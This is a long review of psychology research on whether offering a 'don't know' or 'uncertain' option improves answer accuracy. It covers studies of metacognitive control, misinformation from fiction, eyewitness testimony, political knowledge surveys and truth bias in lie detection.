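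Two of Ackerman's experiments also varied whether people could withhold an answer. In the first, the online groups did not differ significantly in thinking time, overall confidence or the accuracy of all the answers they chose, including those they withheld. The option seems to have let people leave out their weaker answers without much changing how they thought. Accuracy among submitted answers was 74% with "I don't know" and 77% with "Better skip it", compared with 66% for people who had to submit everything. On the general-knowledge questions, it was 65% with "I don't know" and 46% without any option.

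### Asking for help

People who could only ask for help did so on 17% of the general-knowledge questions, less than half as often as others answered "I don't know". Their control sensitivity was lower (0.70 compared with 0.89). Ackerman suggests that the drawbacks of asking put people off, and perhaps also the wish to keep a good opinion of themselves.

The payoffs suggest another reason. Submitting an answer with probability p of being right earns 4p − 2 points on average. If help raises that probability to q, asking for it earns an average of 4q − 3 points, after the one-point deduction for asking. Asking is therefore better only if help raises the chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points. Someone who is 30% sure should ask if she expects help to bring her to 80%, but not if she expects it to bring her to 50%. Because the decision also depends on how much people expect help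 to improve their chances, confidence in the first answer should predict requests for help less well than it predicts "I don't know". Similarly, people may respond differently to a button that sends doubtful claims to a colleague than to one labelled "uncertain".

### The wish to be informative

People may answer despite their doubts because "I don't know" tells the other person so little. Outside true-or-false tasks, they can often compromise by giving a vaguer answer, and Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to this choice. For example, someone unsure how old John F. Kennedy was when he died can say "between 40 and 60" instead of "46". The vaguer answer is more likely to be right but less informative.

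According to the first full version of this extended model, people give the most precise answer that meets their confidence criterion. But someone with almost no idea when Disney released *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* might have to say "between 1880 and 1970" to be 80% sure of being right, and few people would say that in a conversation. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) therefore adds a second criterion, that the answer must be informative enough for the person to find it acceptable. People who know too little to meet both criteria must give either an answer they doubt or one that is uselessly vague.

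In Ackerman and Goldsmith's experiments, people with little knowledge often gave answers that fell short of their own confidence criterion, although they could make them as vague as they liked. When "don't know" was available, they could avoid having to choose between a precise answer and one they were confident in. The option removed a social pressure to be precise, which is a different benefit from the one in the break-even formula.

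The same pressure can make people look more overconfident than they are. Ackerman and Goldsmith discuss a 1997 study in which Yaniv and Foster asked people for ranges wide enough to contain the right number 95% of the time. Only 47% of the ranges contained it, and they would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Overconfidence may explain part of this, but people may also have known that their ranges were too narrow and thought wider ones would be ridiculous.

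A checker in a true-or-false task cannot give a vaguer verdict, so her only alternative to committing herself is to answer "uncertain". She may still avoid that answer if she thinks her editor wants a verdict. Other social information may matter less. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation* found in two experiments that telling people how their memory compared with other people's did not change what they reported.

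### Familiar words

Familiar wording can make people feel that they know an answer when they don't. In *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, 2013), students rated a long list of words for pleasantness, then studied pairs of Polish words. The list had included the first word of half the pairs. In the test, they saw the first word of each pair and either picked its partner from three words or pressed a key for "don't know". Earlier studies had found that this kind of familiarity raises confidence but does not help people recognise the partner.

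In the first experiment, students answered "don't know" to 24% of the pairs with a familiar first word and 30% of the others. The rate was lower for familiar words in all ten such comparisons across the seven experiments, by one to seven percentage points. Everyone could answer "don't know", so the experiments show what makes people more or less likely to choose that option, but not the effect of offering it.

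The extra answers did little harm. In the first experiment, 82% of the answers given were correct for both kinds of pair, and the share of all items answered correctly was slightly higher for familiar pairs (62%, compared with 58%). The students had apparently been withholding answers worth giving. A famous name in a claim might similarly make a fact-checker more willing to answer, with worse results if the checker already answers too readily, but these experiments tested only word pairs.

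### Differences between people

Some people opt out more than others whatever the task. Law and colleagues (2022), in *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering*, suggest that this tendency is a stable trait, separate from confidence and intelligence. But Ackerman points out that they measured confidence in different tasks from the ones where people could opt out. Someone who often chose "Uncertain" may have needed more confidence before answering, or may have felt less sure of their answers in those tasks.

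Ackerman measured both on the same items. In her second experiment, people who were more confident in the answers they withheld also withheld more answers, as one would expect if they had set a higher criterion. This relationship disappeared when she combined the three experiments, as did a tendency for older people to opt out less. In the combined data, people who were more confident in general were also more confident in the answers they withheld. One person's "40% sure" may therefore express more doubt than another's, which makes it hard to compare their criteria.

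### Too few "uncertain" answers, or too many?

Ackerman thinks people, if anything, opt out too rarely. She reports that in three of Law and colleagues' 2022 tasks, each with two possible answers, people chose "Uncertain" on only 4% to 14% of items, with average success rates of 71% to 87%. In three tasks from a 2025 study by the same group, people opted out of 14% to 18% of items, with success rates of 43% to 63%.

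These figures alone do not show that people opted out too rarely. With two possible answers, opting out is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is greater than the benefit of a right answer. A success rate of 43% leaves more room for useful "uncertain" answers, but the right number of them still depends on how harmful an error is and on whether people could tell which of their answers were likely to be wrong.

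Ackerman's 2014 study shows why that second condition matters. One task was to find a word that forms a phrase with each of three others. People answered "I don't know" to about 25% of these puzzles and were right on 55% of the answers they submitted. On misleading problems in mathematics and logic, their success rate was only about 35%, yet they answered "I don't know" only 7% of the time. People typically remain confident in their wrong answers to such problems, so a higher criterion would have helped only if it exceeded that misplaced confidence.

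The losses-only group in Ackerman's 2026 article provides clearer evidence of a reluctance to opt out. These people could gain nothing by submitting an answer, so their best policy was to withhold every one. Only one of the 63 did so, and 12 never opted out. Ackerman suggests that participants still wanted to do well, or to protect their reputation on the recruitment platform. If so, people consider more than the payoffs a researcher announces.

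Arnold and colleagues found that students withheld too many answers. On true-or-false questions, students withheld 32% of their answers, when withholding 12% would have given the best score. They withheld 24% instead of 10% on questions with two named alternatives, and 27% instead of 9% on questions with four. In the experiment with two named alternatives, the answers that students first withheld were right 57% of the time, so students gave up an average of 0.14 points on each.

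The instructions may account for some of this caution. Arnold and colleagues told students to choose "Guess" if they believed they did not know the answer. A student who is 60% sure might reasonably think this applies to her, although she would gain by answering. Ackerman's participants faced an equivalent penalty, and fewer than half of the answers they withheld were right, so on average they lost nothing by withholding them. Ackerman also used different questions, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the wording was responsible.

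### Can people learn a better criterion?

Arnold and colleagues worked out the best rate of withholding from a bias profile, a curve that Higham introduced in 2007. It shows the score a student can expect at each possible rate of withholding. Let f be the share of all the student's answers that are right, and c the penalty for a wrong one. If the student submits a share H of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones, the score per question is

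f × H − c × (1 − f) × F.

A stricter criterion lowers both H and F. The student wants F to fall much faster than H, and whether it does depends on discrimination. Arnold and colleagues measure discrimination by d′, the number of standard deviations between the average feeling of being right for right answers and the average for wrong ones.

Suppose d′ is 1.25, c is 1 and a student gets half the answers right. Using the best criterion, the student submits about 73% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones. This means withholding half of all answers and scoring 0.23 per question, compared with 0 for submitting everything. A student with the same d′ who gets 85% right should withhold only 5% and can expect to score 0.72. Students therefore need different advice even when they are equally good at recognising their errors.

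When students in the first two experiments re-sorted their answers to match their best rate, their average scores rose from 0.43 to 0.48 on true-or-false questions and from 0.54 to 0.61 on questions with two named alternatives. But they were too cautious again on each new test, and by the third test they were no closer to their best rate.

Only the third experiment provides evidence that the advice carried over. The students who had applied their best rate from the first test to the second took a third test, with new questions and no further advice. They withheld fewer answers than they had at first on either earlier test, but still too many. The other students did not change how often they withheld answers, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

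Even the best criterion helps some people more than others. Arnold and colleagues compared how students would rank if everyone withheld answers at their best rate with how they would rank if every answer counted. Students with better discrimination than average ranked higher in the first ranking than in the second, while those with poorer discrimination ranked lower.

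## Does the option reduce wrong verdicts?

A person who answers "uncertain" gives up a verdict that would have been either right or wrong. The option prevents some wrong verdicts if people use it on items they would have got wrong, but it is harder to establish how many right verdicts they also lose. Someone with no idea whether a claim is true would guess right half the time, so answering "uncertain" on ten such claims removes about five wrong verdicts and five right ones. Withholding a verdict is worthwhile when the penalty per error exceeds the number of right verdicts lost divided by the number of wrong ones avoided. For the checker with 100 claims, that threshold was 11/9 points.

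People who have recently read a falsehood might lose more correct answers for each error they avoid. They may feel sure of the falsehood and unsure of what they knew before, and would then withhold correct answers while still giving wrong ones.

### False claims in a story

Three experiments published in Memory & Cognition in 2021 tested this with undergraduates who read a 19-page story in which characters made 16 claims about the real world. Each student read half of the claims in a true form, such as "Frequent tooth brushing prevents gum disease", and half in a false form, with "leads to" instead of "prevents". Similar students had judged these claims with over 90% accuracy in an earlier check, so most readers probably knew the truth beforehand. After a few minutes of puzzles, the students judged 32 statements, half of them about the story's claims, by what they believed about the real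 world.

In the first experiment, 28 students had to answer "true" or "false". They were wrong on 24% of the statements when the story had contained the false version of the claim, and on 11% when it had contained the true one. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated mystery story, were wrong on 12%. Reading the false claims therefore doubled the error rate, while reading the true ones made almost no difference.

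A new group of 28 students could also press a key for "Unsure", which they did for only 7% of the statements. After false claims, they gave 19% wrong answers and 70% right ones. After true claims, they gave 4% wrong answers and 93% right ones. Both error rates were lower than in the first experiment, but the researchers had not randomly assigned students to the two experiments. The second group also gave more right answers after true claims (93%, compared with 89% in the first group). The option to give neither verdict is unlikely to have caused that increase, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

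The third experiment did vary the option. The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups and analysed the answers of 71 of them. One group had to choose "true" or "false". A second could also choose "Unsure" if they were not certain. The third had the same option, but the researchers encouraged its use much more strongly, telling students to give a verdict only if they were very certain and to choose "Unsure" if they felt they had to guess.

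| Group | Version in the story | Wrong | Right | "Unsure" | Accuracy among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | True | 10% | 90% | – | 90% |
| Forced choice | False | 21% | 79% | – | 79% |
| Option | True | 11% | 82% | 7% | 88% |
| Option | False | 16% | 72% | 12% | 82% |
| Option with encouragement | True | 8% | 82% | 10% | 91% |
| Option with encouragement | False | 13% | 67% | 21% | 84% |

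Averaged over both versions, students under forced choice gave 16 wrong answers and 84 right ones per 100 statements. Those with the plain option gave 14 and 77, so they had 2 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. Only the fall in right answers was statistically significant. Students who received the encouragement gave 10 wrong answers and 74 right ones, and both differences from forced choice were significant. By these figures, the plain option is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With encouragement, the threshold is about 1.7 times.

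These ratios are rough because each group had only about 24 students. The encouraged group withheld about 7 more answers per 100 than the group with the plain option, and comparing the two groups suggests that 4 of those 7 would have been wrong. But people should withhold their weakest answers first, so the additional answers should have been better than those withheld without encouragement, and chance probably explains some of the difference. The encouraged group's higher rate of "Unsure" answers was not statistically significant.

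The researchers concluded that students had difficulty using their confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. That seems to fit the group with the plain option. Withholding 9 answers in 100 at random would have removed about 8 right ones and 1 wrong one, which is very close to what happened. The conclusion fits the encouraged group less well. Random withholding at their rate would have removed about 13 right answers and 3 wrong ones, but they gave 10 fewer right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones than the forced-choice group. By this estimate, about 38% of the answers they withheld would have been wrong, more than twice the 16% error rate under forced choice.

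### Did the option undo the harm?

If the option protected students from the false claims in particular, rather than just reducing errors overall, it must have narrowed the difference in wrong answers between the two versions of the story. The false versions raised the share of wrong answers by 11 percentage points under forced choice and by 5 points in each group with the option, which looks like a reduction of about half.

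However, the false versions also lowered the share of right answers, by 11 points under forced choice, 10 with the plain option and 15 with encouragement. Students who had read a false claim and could answer "Unsure" made fewer errors, but they also often withheld answers they would have got right. Someone who needs a definite verdict on these statements was no better off with the option than without it.

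None of these differences between the groups was statistically significant. Each student judged only eight statements about claims that the story had presented falsely, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the second experiment, however, the error rates after true and false claims differed by 15 points, slightly more than the 13 in the first.

### Falsehoods that feel known

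The students' confidence ratings help explain why the option gave so little protection. In the first experiment, students rated their confidence in their answers from 1 ("random guess") to 5 ("sure of answer"). After reading true claims, they gave their right answers an average rating of 4.48 and their wrong answers 3.44. After false claims, the averages were 4.14 and 3.72. Reading a falsehood had made students less sure when they were right and more sure when they were wrong, so the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from about 1 point to 0.4.

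When students can answer "Unsure", a student who knows that tooth brushing prevents gum disease may begin to doubt it and withhold a right verdict. A student who now believes the opposite may be too confident to choose "Unsure", so the wrong verdict stays. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the problem is in monitoring, which is how students judge whether their answers are right. A stricter criterion for answering removes more right and wrong answers, but it cannot single out the errors that students are confident about.

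Encouraging students to be cautious did not solve this problem. When students in the encouraged group were wrong after a false claim, their average confidence was 3.79, about the same as in the other groups. They had withheld the answers that felt like guesses, so the remaining errors were ones they found convincing. The researchers did not ask for confidence in the withheld answers, so we cannot tell how much students doubted them.

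People easily recall statements they have read recently, and they often treat this ease as a sign that the statements are true. Similarly, familiar words in Hanczakowski and colleagues' experiments made people less willing to answer "don't know". After reading a false claim in fiction, people sometimes even believe they already knew it. Rapp and Withall (2023), reviewing research on confidence and misinformation, note that even brief exposure to a falsehood can create a mismatch between what people know and how sure they are of it.

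### Witnesses who knew they had been misled

*Trace-Strength and Source-Monitoring Accounts of Accuracy and Metacognitive Resolution*, a study of eyewitness memory by Higham, Luna and Bloomfield, had more success. Eighteen psychology students looked at 15 photographs of a staged murder and, after each one, read a description that misreported one detail. The researchers warned them about this at the start and, before the memory test, told them that exactly half of the 30 questions concerned the misreported details.

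Each question had two answers. Students chose one, then decided whether they were confident enough to testify to it in court. Everyone could decline to testify, so the experiment did not compare students with and without that option. But because students had to choose an answer first, the researchers knew which withheld answers were right.

| | Details not misreported | Misreported details |
|---|---|---|
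| Share of answers testified to | 53% | 54% |
| Accuracy of answers testified to | 92% | 86% |
| Accuracy of withheld answers | 61% | 49% |

If students had testified to all their answers about 100 misreported details, about 69 would have been right and 31 wrong. They withheld 46 answers, which left about 46 right and 8 wrong. They lost roughly one right answer for each wrong one they avoided, the same ratio as if they had withheld only blind guesses. On the other details, they lost about 29 right answers to avoid 18 wrong ones.

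Yet students did not withhold answers to the misleading questions more often than answers to the others, and their testimony was still less accurate on the misreported details. The option therefore improved accuracy a great deal but did not remove the effect of the misinformation. The result of the story experiments was similar.

A second experiment with 40 students produced the same pattern. These students read a single misleading summary after seeing all the photographs, and the researchers warned them only just before the test. Each question offered two specific answers and two vague ones, with one of each kind correct. For a DVD in one photograph, the options were "Basic", "Grease", "an action film" and "a musical film". Students could choose "don't know", but then had to give their best guess. They chose an answer straight away on about three-quarters of the questions. Those answers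 were right about 83% of the time when the summary had reported the detail correctly, and about 70% of the time when it had not.

Higham and colleagues also tried to vary how much students worried about errors. They told half the students that they were the only witness and that a mistake could ruin the investigation. They told the other half that there were several witnesses and the police needed specific leads. The first group gave specific answers 53% of the time and the second group 64%. The groups hardly differed in how often they answered "don't know" (about 26% and 21%). When the cautious students could give a vaguer answer, they apparently preferred that to giving none.

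### Why the witnesses did better

The witnesses could use their confidence more effectively than people in earlier research on misinformation. In a 2000 study by Tomes and Katz, the gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.61 for ordinary details but only 0.05 for details on which people had been misled, so confidence was almost useless for deciding which of those details to withhold. In Higham and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation was 0.55 for both kinds of detail.

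They attribute the difference largely to their warnings. Without a warning, people may choose the answer that feels most familiar. A false detail from a recent text can feel as familiar as the true one from the photograph, so people accept it with confidence. Someone who knows that the text contained errors has a reason to ask where the memory came from, a process psychologists call source monitoring. If she remembers how a word looked on the page, she may infer that the detail came from the text and lower her confidence in it.

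However, everyone in these experiments received a warning, so the comparison is with other studies, which also differed in other ways. Higham and colleagues had also used many more misleading details per person than usual. *Confidence-Accuracy Resolution and Misinformation* describes the evidence as mixed on whether people can use confidence to recognise misled memories.

Readers in the story experiments got no warning that some claims were false. They also had less to check a claim against if they became suspicious. A witness can try to remember a photograph, but few people remember where they learned that tooth brushing prevents gum disease. The courtroom setting may also have made witnesses more willing to withhold answers. They withheld nearly half in the first experiment, compared with 7% to 16% in the groups of readers who could answer "Unsure". Like the witnesses, a fact-checker knows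 that a claim may be false, but often has to rely on general knowledge, as the readers did.

### Does "don't know" hide knowledge?

In the encouraged group of the story experiment, about 62% of the withheld answers would have been right. That is better than guessing, which suggests that some students answered "Unsure" about things they partly knew. Survey researchers, who use factual questions to measure how much the public knows about politics, have long disagreed about whether this is common.

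The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that personality affects people's willingness to guess, so when a survey offers "don't know", a difference in boldness can look like a difference in knowledge. Suppose two people each know the answers to 6 of 10 true-or-false questions. One guesses on the other four and would score 8 on average, while the other answers "don't know" to those four and scores 6. Mondak also argued that such surveys underestimate what the public knows, and he recommended closed questions that do not explicitly offer the option, as in educational tests.

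The argument about boldness holds even if people guess at random. Requiring both people to answer gives each an expected score of 8, although neither knows more than before. The argument about hidden knowledge needs evidence that people who say "don't know" would do better than chance if they had to answer.

In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007), Sturgis, Allum and Smith asked people who had first chosen "don't know" to give their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance, so there was little sign that people knew more than their first answer suggested. If the same holds for a true-or-false check, a verdict that an editor presses out of a doubtful checker would be right only about half the time.

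Luskin and Bullock reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from a randomised experiment with people in live interviews. *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* (2021) repeated their test on three online platforms. The result was the same on the Cooperative Congressional Election Study and Google Surveys. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, however, people did hide knowledge by answering "don't know". The researchers' explanation is that workers there learn to avoid errors because they often face attention checks and other quality controls.

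That explanation fits Koriat and Goldsmith's model, since people who expect a penalty for errors should withhold even some answers that have a fair chance of being right. The answers that experienced online workers withhold may therefore be correct more often than those withheld by ordinary survey respondents, so researchers who recruit such workers should be careful about applying their results to other people.

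Some people who know an answer still say "don't know", but probably not many. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* puts the figure at roughly 3% of people who know the answer to a closed question, based on several earlier studies. The share of "don't know" responses that hide knowledge is a different figure. If 60 people in 100 know an answer and 20 say "don't know", fewer than 2 of those 20 would be hiding knowledge.

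Jessee (2017) used a statistical model to relate each kind of response to people's general level of political knowledge. "Don't know" indicated less knowledge than a right answer or even a wrong one. For instance, a person might confuse two politicians because she has heard of both, while someone who has heard of neither says "don't know". This result is evidence against treating "don't know" as a sign of partial knowledge. A wrong answer can still be worse than "don't know", since an editor who prints a confident mistake is worse off than one who prints nothing.

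The survey results and the story experiments are compatible if people say "don't know" for different reasons. Many survey respondents may never have learned the fact, so pressing them for an answer yields only guesses. The students in the story experiments had mostly known the facts, but the story made them doubt what they knew. Arnold and colleagues' students were also too cautious about things they partly knew.

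Another way to check whether people are withholding guesses is to ask them the same question twice. Guesses tend to change between occasions, so if people leave them out, the remaining answers should be more consistent. In *Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton found that a "don't know" category made answers more consistent for factual knowledge, but not for questions about concepts or personal identity. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but the result suggests that people can tell when they don't know a fact more easily than when they are wavering on a judgement, such as whether a vague statement counts as true.

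### The objection that people stop thinking

The social psychologist Jon Krosnick has raised a different objection to the option. Answering a question takes effort, so people sometimes satisfice, meaning they settle for a response that is merely good enough, and "don't know" makes this easy. If they had to answer, some might search their memory for longer and find the answer. The option would then prevent some right verdicts without the person or the researcher knowing it.

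Pressing people who answer "don't know" for a guess only partly tests this objection. If they have knowledge they could easily retrieve, their guesses should be better than chance, and Sturgis and colleagues found that they were not. But people who did not bother to think the first time may not bother the second time either, and would then guess at chance even if they had that knowledge.

In Ackerman's first experiment, the option did not significantly change how long online participants spent on the analogies, which is some evidence that it did not change their effort. But they had to choose an answer before they could withhold it, so opting out saved them no work. A survey that shows "don't know" alongside the other responses makes it easier to stop early.

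Removing the option does not necessarily make people think harder. Someone who wants to finish quickly can click "true" as easily as "don't know". For that person, the option replaces a careless verdict with a "don't know", which is better for an editor. Krosnick's objection applies only to people who would make a real effort if they had to answer.

Other evidence suggests that "don't know" often reflects real doubt. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) compared 161 questions from 11 surveys. When more people said "don't know" to a question, those who did answer it were less confident on average, and the share of "don't know" responses explained about half of the variation in average confidence. Laziness alone would not easily explain this pattern, but difficult questions may encourage both doubt and laziness, so the result does not rule out satisficing. Waters (2021) similarly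 suggests that the many people who say they do not know their risk of disease may be reporting a genuine lack of knowledge.

Much of the dispute has been about opinions, for which there are no wrong verdicts to count. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* summarises earlier arguments that a "don't know" option reduces the number of usable answers without improving them. In its own experiment, an online survey in the United States, including the option affected estimates of public opinion. This result does not show which estimate is closer to what people think, whereas a researcher can look up the answer to a factual claim.

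### Looking for more information

A person who cannot tell whether a news story is true may be able to search for more information. In *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Godel and colleagues asked people to evaluate popular articles within 48 hours of publication and encouraged some of them to search online. Encouraging people to search made them more likely to believe true articles, but it also increased belief in false or misleading ones by roughly the same amount.

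More information sometimes helped people judge articles more accurately, such as when they could read the full text instead of only the headline and opening, or when they could see the source. An online search may work less well for a new false story because reliable sources have not yet covered it, so the searcher finds little to contradict it.

Aslett and colleagues' results show that resolving doubt can create errors. If a checker would have answered "uncertain" about a false story but searches first and then answers "true", the search has added a wrong verdict that the option would have prevented. However, the results do not show whether offering the option prevents errors, because the study varied the information people received, not the responses they could give.

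## Does the option remove the lean towards "true"?

People who judge whether speakers are lying answer "truth" more often than the speakers are truthful, so they accept false statements more often than they reject true ones. Psychologists call this truth bias. If people are guessing "truth" when they don't know, an "uncertain" option should remove much of the bias. If they instead believe a statement as soon as they understand it, they have no doubt to report, and the option should make little difference.

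### Belief or a guess?

Spinoza held that people believe a statement in the course of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards. Descartes thought that people could understand a statement and remain undecided. In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, the Cartesian view is that people can store a statement in memory with a "true" tag, a "false" tag or no tag. On the Spinozan view, people treat a statement as true unless they have added a "false" tag.

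Gilbert, Krull and Malone supported Spinoza's view in 1990 with experiments that interrupted people as they learned. In one, participants read definitions of invented words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The word "true" or "false" then appeared, and on some trials participants had to respond to a tone that sounded three-quarters of a second later. They later tended to remember the interrupted definitions as true. The researchers concluded that people had believed each definition at first and that the tone had stopped them from "unbelieving" the false ones.

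Their view still has supporters. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people generally believe what others say even when they know it is false, and *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* uses the theory to explain why hurried readers may accept what they find online. But the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* describes some exceptions. Even distracted people quickly recognise "soft soap is edible" as false, and someone who learns that "Amy is liberal" is false tends to remember that Amy is conservative.

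In his doctoral thesis, *Lie Detection*, Street (2013) objects that a forced choice cannot distinguish belief from a guess. Suppose someone remembers that three statements were true and three were false, but has no idea about four others. If she guesses "true" for all four, she gives seven "true" answers and three "false" ones, just as she would if she believed the four. With an "uncertain" option, she should choose "uncertain" for those four if she was guessing and "true" if she believed them.

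Street (2016) points out that "truth" is usually the better guess because most statements people hear are true. On his Adaptive Lie Detector account, people who can't tell from behaviour whether a speaker is lying rely on what they know about the situation, so they should lean towards "lie" where they expect lies. In *First Person*, Street concludes that people make informed judgements that more often come out as "truth", and that they have no built-in truth bias.

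### Bias and ability

To test these views, a researcher has to separate bias from the ability to tell truths from lies. Suppose a listener hears 100 truths and 100 lies, and each statement seems honest to him to some degree. The truths seem more honest on average, by half a standard deviation, but the two sets overlap a great deal. He answers "truth" whenever a statement seems honest enough. The table shows what happens if he changes only how honest a statement has to seem.

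| Standard for answering "truth" | Truths judged "truth" | Lies judged "truth" | All "truth" answers | Right answers | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 23 | 63 | 117 | −0.67 |
| Neutral | 60 | 40 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| Lenient | 77 | 60 | 137 | 117 | 0.67 |

The listener answers "truth" more than twice as often under the lenient standard as under the strict one, but gets the same number right because he accepts 37 more truths and 37 more lies. Truths still seem half a standard deviation more honest to him than lies, so his ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

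The last column is the measure of bias that Street and his colleagues use. If T is the share of truths judged "truth" and L the share of lies judged "truth", it equals

[TL − (1 − T)(1 − L)] / [TL + (1 − T)(1 − L)].

The scale for the lean towards "true" runs from −1, when every answer is "lie", to +1, when every answer is "truth". A separate scale measures ability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

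An experiment in Street's thesis produced this kind of change. He told 83 students that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers in a set of videos were honest, when half were. The students judged 48%, 55% and 72% of the statements to be true, respectively. Their ability to tell lies from truths did not differ significantly across the three conditions. The experiment shows that expectations can move the lean, but it did not test an uncertain option, because every student had to answer "lie" or "truth". Some students may also have given the answers they thought the researcher wanted.

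### Judging while the speaker talks

Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, varied whether participants had the "uncertain" option. The details here come from Street's thesis. Participants watched videos of 18 speakers, half of them lying, who described their first impressions of the people of a country. Each speaker had told a supposed film director about one country they had visited and one they had not. The videos averaged about 33 seconds.

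Throughout each video, participants held down a key to show what they currently thought. One group of 23 had keys for "lie" and "truth", while another group of 22 also had one for "unsure". The second group held the "unsure" key about 35% of the time in the first fifth of a video and 17% in the last fifth. The researchers left out the "unsure" responses and compared the rest.

Average bias was 0.35 under forced choice and 0.12 with the option, a statistically significant difference. Neither group could tell truths from lies better than chance, so the option reduced the lean towards "true" without changing people's ability to tell the two apart. Street and Richardson concluded that people do not automatically believe what they hear, but can appear to when they have to judge it true or false.

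The evidence that the option reduced the lean towards "true" is stronger than the evidence that it removed it. Over the whole video, the data from the group with the option were only 1.6 times as likely if there was no lean as if there was some. For the first fifth of the video, they were about 3 times as likely, which is still modest evidence.

A defender of Spinoza could also object that the measurements came too late. The first fifth of a video lasted 6.6 seconds on average, perhaps long enough to believe a speaker and then have doubts. Street therefore analysed the first ten seconds separately, in two-second steps. "Truth" made up 60% of the verdicts under forced choice and 37% with the option, but these figures come from only 12 and 8 people respectively, because many participants had not pressed a key early enough.

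### Adding a distraction

Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, tried to prevent second thoughts by distracting people, as Gilbert and colleagues had done. Participants watched 20 silent eight-second clips, each followed by the word "Lie" or "Truth". On eight trials a tone sounded while the word was on the screen, and participants had to press a key as quickly as possible. They later saw still pictures of 16 of the speakers and tried to recall whether each had lied.

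The researchers randomly assigned 42 of the people they analysed to forced choice and 39 to a version with an "unsure" response. The second group chose "unsure" for 10% of its answers, and the researchers again left these out.

| Share of verdicts that were "truth" | After a tone | Without a tone |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 56% | 47% |
| With "unsure" | 51% | 48% |

The tone significantly increased the share of "truth" verdicts when people were forced to choose, but not when they had the option. In the group with the option, the data were about 11 times as likely if the tone had no effect on bias as if it had one. People who missed the feedback apparently guessed "truth" when they had to answer, as Street and Kingstone had predicted.

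This is better evidence against the Spinozan reading of Gilbert's experiments than against truth bias in general, because participants had already been told the right answers and only had to remember them. A fact-checker who must work out whether a claim is true may guess differently from someone who has forgotten what a researcher said. The lean was also small to begin with.

People might still believe a statement unconsciously while pressing "unsure". Street and Kingstone accept that their experiment cannot rule this out, but reply that Gilbert and colleagues inferred automatic belief from the same kind of deliberate response. If those responses cannot show what people believe, the original evidence for Spinoza's view fails too. Confidence ratings have produced mixed results, and *Processing of veracity cues* reports some patterns that fit Spinoza's view and others that fit Descartes's.

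### The opposite result

An earlier experiment with the same videos had the opposite result. In *Are You Hiding Something From Me?* (Street and Richardson, 2014), 39 people had to choose "lie" or "truth" after each video, and 40 could also answer "unsure". Average truth bias was 0.38 with the option and 0.16 under forced choice, although the researchers had expected the option to reduce it. The ability to tell lies from truths was 0.62 in both groups.

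In 100 videos, people in the forced-choice group answered "truth" 54 times and "lie" 46 times. Those who could also answer "unsure" did so 17 times, and answered "truth" 50 times and "lie" 33 times. Only the fall in "lie" answers was significant. The next table changes 17 of the forced-choice answers to "unsure" in different ways, to show why it matters which answers people give up.

| Source of the 17 "unsure" answers | "Truth" | "Lie" | "Truth" as a share of verdicts |
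|---|---|---|---|
| All from "truth" | 37 | 46 | 45% |
| From both in proportion | 45 | 38 | 54% |
| All from "lie" | 54 | 29 | 65% |
| Actual result | 50 | 33 | 60% |

People with the option were therefore no more willing to believe speakers. They answered "truth" to half of all the videos, and half of the speakers were honest. The lean appears only when the researcher leaves out the "unsure" answers, and then it is larger than under forced choice. Both figures are correct, but which one matters depends on how the answers are used. An editor who prints whatever a checker passes as true would print slightly less than before, while someone who relies on the checker to catch lies would receive 33 warnings instead of 46.

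Street and Richardson suggest two reasons why "unsure" mostly replaced "lie". People may suspect a lie but answer "unsure" because they hesitate to accuse anyone without good evidence. Or they may really be undecided, and guess "lie" only when they have to choose, because they have learned that lies leave them less certain than truths do.

The researchers report that people answered "unsure" more often to lies than to truths, but this fits both explanations, since people who can partly detect lies should also suspect liars more often. The figures also contain an error. Half the speakers lied, so the reported "unsure" rates of 39% for lies and 26% for truths should give an overall rate of about 32.5%, but the paper gives 17%. The counts of "truth" and "lie" answers match the 17%.

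Another experiment in Street's thesis casts some doubt on the idea that politeness makes people believe others. He showed people silent, moving stick figures, and led some to believe they were recordings of real speakers and others that they were computer animations. This made no difference to truth bias. People might still be cautious about a serious verdict for reasons other than politeness.

### Can differences between the tasks explain the results?

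The researchers calculated bias the same way in the 2014 and 2015 experiments, leaving out "unsure" answers, so scoring cannot explain why the results disagree. Street suggests that the difference comes from when people answered. People who have heard only a few words lack information, so they rely on knowing that most people are honest and guess "truth". People who have heard everything and still can't decide may treat their doubt as a sign of deception and guess "lie". Letting people answer "unsure" instead of guessing would then reduce truth bias early in a statement and increase it at the end.

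This explanation would reconcile the two experiments, but the 2015 data give it little support. By the last fifth of a video, participants had heard most of the statement and were unsure 17% of the time, the same rate as in the 2014 experiment. If the explanation were right, the option should by then have stopped reducing the lean towards "true", or begun to increase it. But the difference between the groups did not change significantly as the videos went on. With only 45 participants, the experiment could easily have missed such a change.

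"Unsure" may also have meant different things in the two experiments. In the 2015 experiment, everyone had to choose "lie" or "truth" once the video ended, so holding the "unsure" key meant only that they hadn't decided yet. In the 2014 experiment, "unsure" was a final answer, and people could use it to avoid making an accusation. To find out whether this matters, a researcher would have to change only whether "unsure" counts as a final answer.

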